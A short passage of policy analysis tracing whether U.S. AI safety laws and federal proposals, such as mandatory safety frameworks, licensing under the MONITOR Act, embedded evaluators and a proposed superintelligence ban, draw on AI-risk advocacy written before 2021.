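Of these provisions, the requirement to publish a safety framework has the best-documented history. Anthropic wrote the first framework, other companies copied it, and legislators made publication compulsory. But the law took its content from companies in 2023, not from a book or letter of the earlier period. Nobody has shown that any of these provisions copies a text written before 2021.

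The proposals before Congress go further than the state laws. Transformer reported on 4 December 2026 that three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much like the licence that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Recent accidents and public alarm explain the timing of these proposals at least as well as advocacy before 2020 does.

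A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright. Casar's more immediate aim is to ban AI that builds better AI. I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s, and the Asilomar Principles called only for strict control of it. The bill is the one most obviously derived from the advocates' ideas, but like the other federal proposals, it has not become law.
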